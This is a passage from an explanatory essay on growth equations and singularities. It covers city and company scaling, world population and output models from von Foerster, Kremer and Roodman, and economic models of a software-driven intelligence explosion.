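Two earlier studies tried to separate the effect of city size from other influences. *Scaling trajectories of cities*, a study of Swedish wages, estimated that a doubling of population goes with a 9.4% rise in the average wage within a city over time, other things being equal, compared with a 3.9% difference across cities. These figures correspond to exponents of about 1.13 and 1.06. The result was not robust in labour markets with fewer than 75,000 inhabitants. In Brazil, Ribeiro and colleagues found that longitudinal exponents for GDP varied from city to city and were at first well above the cross-sectional exponent. When they removed the nationwide trend and kept only fast-growing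 cities, the average longitudinal exponent came close to the cross-sectional one. Marquis and Barthelemy object that the agreement appears only after this adjustment. The growth equation requires some such adjustment because it holds Y0 fixed between resets. But an average over fast-growing cities is weak evidence about slow-growing ones or about any single city.

### What the growth equation can use

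The exponent in the equation should measure the effect of adding people to a city while everything else stays the same. A cross-sectional exponent also includes the effects of every other difference between large and small cities, and an unadjusted longitudinal exponent includes those of everything else that changed over the same years. So there is no good reason to put the familiar 1.15 into the equation and calculate a date from it. The adjusted Swedish figure is closer to the effect of population alone, but it doesn't establish the direction of cause. A city where wages rise for some other reason will attract migrants, so its wages and population will rise together even if size adds nothing to productivity.

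Migration also limits how widely the equation can apply, because cities that grow by attracting each other's residents cannot all grow faster than exponentially, whatever their exponents.

None of this shows that city growth is bounded. A city settles at a finite size only if upkeep catches up with output, and Marquis and Barthelemy did not measure upkeep. Growth could accelerate even if β were exactly 1 and larger cities had no advantage in output per person. The population would then grow at a rate of (Y0 − R)/E, which rises whenever technology raises Y0 faster than upkeep. Whether such growth reached a singularity would depend on how Y0 changed over time, which a comparison of large and small cities cannot show.

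## From cities to companies, the world economy and AI

In *What Can Blue Whales Shrews and Megacities Tell Us About Energy Systems*, a podcast from the investment bank William Blair, West described one generic growth equation for animals, plants, companies, cities and the whole globe. The equation is easiest to test on companies, because there are thousands of them and they disappear often enough to count.

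### Companies

The 2007 paper suggested that its conclusions might extend to businesses, which would then need ever faster innovation to keep growing. West later concluded otherwise, reporting in *Scale* that the sales, profits and assets of listed US companies rise with the number of employees to a power of about 0.9. The data are much more scattered than those for animals, but with an exponent below 1, the equation predicts that a company's growth levels off at a final size.

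As with animals, when the exponent is this close to 1, a small gain in efficiency can raise the limit a long way. Economists have often started instead from Gibrat's law, the hypothesis that a company's expected percentage growth does not depend on its size, which corresponds to β = 1 and exponential growth. *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (2021) extends the scaling approach to look for a mechanism behind such patterns. It tracks the capital that profits and financing bring into a company, and tests the resulting equation on over 30,000 US and 3,000 Chinese firms.

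The evidence on how companies die is better. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015), which West and Bettencourt co-wrote, followed more than 25,000 companies listed in North America between 1950 and 2009. A company's chance of disappearing in a given year was roughly constant, regardless of its age. Companies that both entered and left the records during the period had an estimated half-life of about seven years, but that sample leaves out the long-lived ones. Including the survivors lowers the death rate to 5.8% a year, which gives a half-life of 12 years. At that rate, about one company in 330 would last a century on the stock market.

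Cities hardly ever disappear, unlike companies, but company deaths are not much like animal deaths. An adult animal's risk of dying within the year rises with age, whereas a company's risk of disappearing does not. West argues that rules and administration gradually crowd out new ideas in companies, which would imply a death rate that rises with age. The growth equation predicts a size at which growth stops, but it doesn't predict death.

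The study also defines "death" broadly, so a firm that a rival buys at a high price counts the same as one that fails. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45% of the deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%.

### One planet

West extended the argument to the whole economy in the last part of *Scale* and has since developed it in interviews. In the Santa Fe Institute's 2020 podcast *Geoffrey West on Scaling, Open-Ended Growth, and Accelerating Crisis/Innovation Cycles*, he compared humanity to Sisyphus, except that our rock gets bigger and our mountain higher after every climb. He illustrated the shrinking intervals between innovations with the steps from mainframes to laptops to information technology, but admitted he was making up the numbers.

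West also said that he had been wrong to equate innovation with technology. He said the solution might be a cultural change that preserved new ideas and high living standards without growth, but that nobody knows whether this is possible. In 2024 he told Nate Hagens, on The Great Simplification, that replacing fossil fuels would help enormously but would not remove the threat of a "socioeconomic heart attack", because social networks would still push people to want more and do everything faster. He estimates that an American already uses about 11,000 watts, compared with the 100 watts a resting body needs.

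West described two ways to apply the theory to the planet, treating it either as the sum of its cities or as a single entity, and said both were works in progress.

The superlinear scaling of cities carries over to the world economy only if existing cities get bigger. If the urban population doubles because there are twice as many cities of the same sizes, output only doubles. West told William Blair that very large cities break up into semi-autonomous parts. In Bettencourt's geometric model, that would push the exponent back towards 1.

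The planet as a whole has nothing to be compared with, so it has no cross-sectional exponent and only one history to fit. West uses the Great Acceleration, a set of graphs by the Earth-system scientist Will Steffen and colleagues in which many measures of human activity rise sharply after about 1950. He told Hagens that his equations agree "beautifully" with these data, though he called the results "postdictions" because they concern the past. Much of the theory was still unpublished, so outsiders could not check the fit.

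A singularity requires doubling times that shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it never reaches a singularity, although on ordinary axes its graph seems to turn sharply upward near the end wherever you stop it. Anything that grows by 3% a year, for example, doubles every 23 years. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) disputes that there was a sudden acceleration around 1950 and finds that world output has settled into exponential growth. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates show growth slowing from 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973 to roughly 3% afterwards, which raised the doubling time from about 14 years to more than 20.

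### Carroll's reading, and West on AI

Sean Carroll heard West present the global argument in a lecture at Johns Hopkins University in 2024 and recorded a podcast episode in response. Carroll (2024) had never worried much about a technological singularity. In the version that Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil popularised, AI designs better AI in a runaway loop. Carroll considered Kurzweil's counts of technological breakthroughs arbitrary. He found West more persuasive because West had data on how quickly people adopt new technologies, and because his argument did not depend on AI, since innovation could be speeding up for many reasons.

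The growth equation does not include adoption speed, however. People can adopt a new app faster than they adopted the telephone because the phones and networks it needs already exist, even if output per person is growing no faster than before.

Carroll disagrees with West about what might happen at a singularity. West's lecture included a graph of the heat capacity of propane, which shoots up towards infinity at a certain temperature. The propane changes into a different state there rather than ceasing to exist. West nevertheless argued that continual innovation could avoid the singularity. Carroll thinks society may instead go through something like a phase transition and settle into a different equilibrium, perhaps 50 to 100 years from now. He offers this as a suggestion, and warns that we cannot tell from a short, noisy record whether growth is exponential or heading for a singularity.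 The analogy is also loose because a physicist can approach the critical temperature from either side and repeat the experiment.

West has said little about AI. In 2020 he named driverless cars as a possible next paradigm shift and doubted that the internet would solve the problem of growth. AI doesn't come up in his interviews with Hagens and William Blair. The published description of his January 2026 appearance on '74PODCAST's *URBAN NATURE* covers cities, urbanisation and sustainability, but not AI. Segal's *Geoffrey West: On AI* is a book-length AI simulation that West neither wrote nor endorsed, so it isn't evidence of his views.

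### More people, more ideas

The idea that human growth might lead to a singularity is older than West's work on cities. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates and found that it became infinite on 13 November 2026. The formula's estimate for 1990 was only about 6% too low, but for the start of 2026 it gives roughly 205 billion people, compared with an actual population of about 8.3 billion.

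The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for such a curve in 1993. With the amount of land fixed, output depends on technology A and population N:

Y = A × N^α, with α below 1

Kremer assumed that for most of history, population rose whenever output per person exceeded subsistence, until it was back at that level. Population then grows in step with technology, at 1/(1 − α) times its rate. He also assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something and that everyone can use the result, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to N. Putting the two together gives

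dN/dt = k N²

where k is a constant. Each doubling of the population halves the time needed for the next one, and the population becomes infinite at a finite date.

Kremer's model relies on ideas that spread to everyone at no extra cost, not on cities or a superlinear exponent. For West, a reset through innovation postpones the singularity, whereas in Kremer's model a steady flow of inventions drives the population towards it.

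Kremer found that population had grown faster when it was larger, from prehistory until the middle of the twentieth century. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another after the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World, which had started with the most land and people, had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The model predicts this order, but the comparison covers only a handful of regions, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

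In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2000), Johansen and Sornette found faster-than-exponential growth in both population and economic output, and put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. They knew that population growth had already peaked, in 1970 by their data. They interpreted the peak as the rounding-off that friction and finite size produce near a real singularity, and suggested that the world had begun its transition to a new regime. This may be right, but the theory is hard to test if both acceleration and slowdown count as evidence for it.

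David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a similar equation to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years in 2020. He allowed for random shocks, so the result was a range of possible futures instead of a single date. Without the shocks, the equation is

dY/dt = s Y^(1+B) + δ Y

This equation has the same form as the growth equation for cities, with 1 + B in place of β. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises its growth rate by 46%. His median estimate for the date of the singularity was 2047.

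When δ is negligible, the time left until the singularity is 1/(B × the current growth rate). A singularity in 2047 therefore implies that output was growing by almost 7% a year in 2020. The actual trend was about 3%, and Roodman acknowledged that recent growth had fallen short of the model's predictions. Most of the early figures are also rough and based largely on population estimates, so they add little independent evidence. The economist Phil Trammell told the research group Epoch AI that real GDP "is not a quantity", a problem he connects with the arrival of new goods. If he is right, an infinite GDP would not have to mean an infinite amount of anything.

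### How falling fertility broke the loop

World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, when there were just over 3 billion people. If the growth rate had stayed proportional to population, as in Kremer's equation, it would now be above 5%. According to the United Nations' 2024 estimates, it is below 1%. Women had about five children on average in the 1960s and now have between two and three. The UN expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline.

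This happened while output was still rising. As people became richer and better educated, and fewer of their children died, they chose to have smaller families. They spent the extra output on a higher standard of living and more schooling for each child. Kremer's paper allowed for this change. A larger population still produced more ideas, which still raised output, but higher output no longer led to a larger population.

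West's equation also assumes that a surplus leads to new inhabitants. A city can offset low fertility through migration, but the world can't, so the demographic slowdown weakens the global argument more than the urban one.

### Artificial workers

AI could restore the link, because people can use extra output to build more computers. In recent growth models, output pays for chips, the chips run artificial researchers, and the researchers' ideas raise output. This cycle doesn't require waiting twenty years for a new worker to grow up.

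These models are largely independent of West's work. Kremer published 14 years before the paper on cities, and the AI models come from the same branch of economics as his, the study of how research produces growth. They use the same mathematics as West but not his urban exponents, so the AI models would be unaffected if those exponents were exactly 1, and an AI-driven acceleration would not show that West is right about cities.

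*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes feedback through software alone, through software and chip technology, and through a "full stack" that also includes chip production. The full stack most resembles Kremer's loop, and Forethought considers it very likely to accelerate eventually. Feedback through software alone could accelerate sooner, because it doesn't require building factories.

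Suppose that each doubling of all the research done so far, K, doubles the efficiency of AI software r times. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the pace of research is proportional to that efficiency, which gives

dK/dt = c K^r

where c is a constant. This is the growth equation without upkeep, and r has the role of β. If r is 1, software doubles at constant intervals. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, so a first doubling of three months leads to a singularity after about 27 months. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last and progress slows down, even though AI is doing all the work.

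Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from past research that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, meaning that r could be above 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates what would follow. The result depends on how much full automation speeds up research at first, the returns to further research, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. The limit rules out a true singularity. The simulation gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would.

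A shortage of computing power could stop the acceleration. Automated researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think, and the simulation keeps the number of chips fixed. If research effort were proportional to the square root of artificial labour times the square root of computing power, r would have to exceed 2 instead of 1 for progress to accelerate. In the wider economy, any task that AI cannot do has a similar effect. If AI made nine-tenths of the steps in a project instantaneous, the project would still take a tenth of its former time.

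Whether growth reaches a singularity also depends on how long each new system takes to build. Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a true singularity is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, because the time for each cycle of the feedback loop would have to fall rapidly towards zero. If each generation of AI took three months to train and improved on the last by a growing factor, first 2, then 4, then 16, capability would grow faster than exponentially. It would still be finite at every date, because there would be only four generations a year. The logarithmic version of the city equation also gives growth that is faster than exponential but finite at every date.

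In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, even if AI research were fully automated. On the simplest reading, a 10% improvement in AI would lead to a further 1% or 2%, then a few tenths of a percent at most, and all the further gains together would add no more than a quarter of the original one. His reasons include sharply diminishing returns and the exponentially growing resources that AI companies need just to keep up the current pace.

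Naam still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology. This is compatible with his argument, because even a capability that doubles every four months does not lead to a singularity unless the doubling time shrinks. He concedes he may be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he calls for better data on how strong the feedback is.
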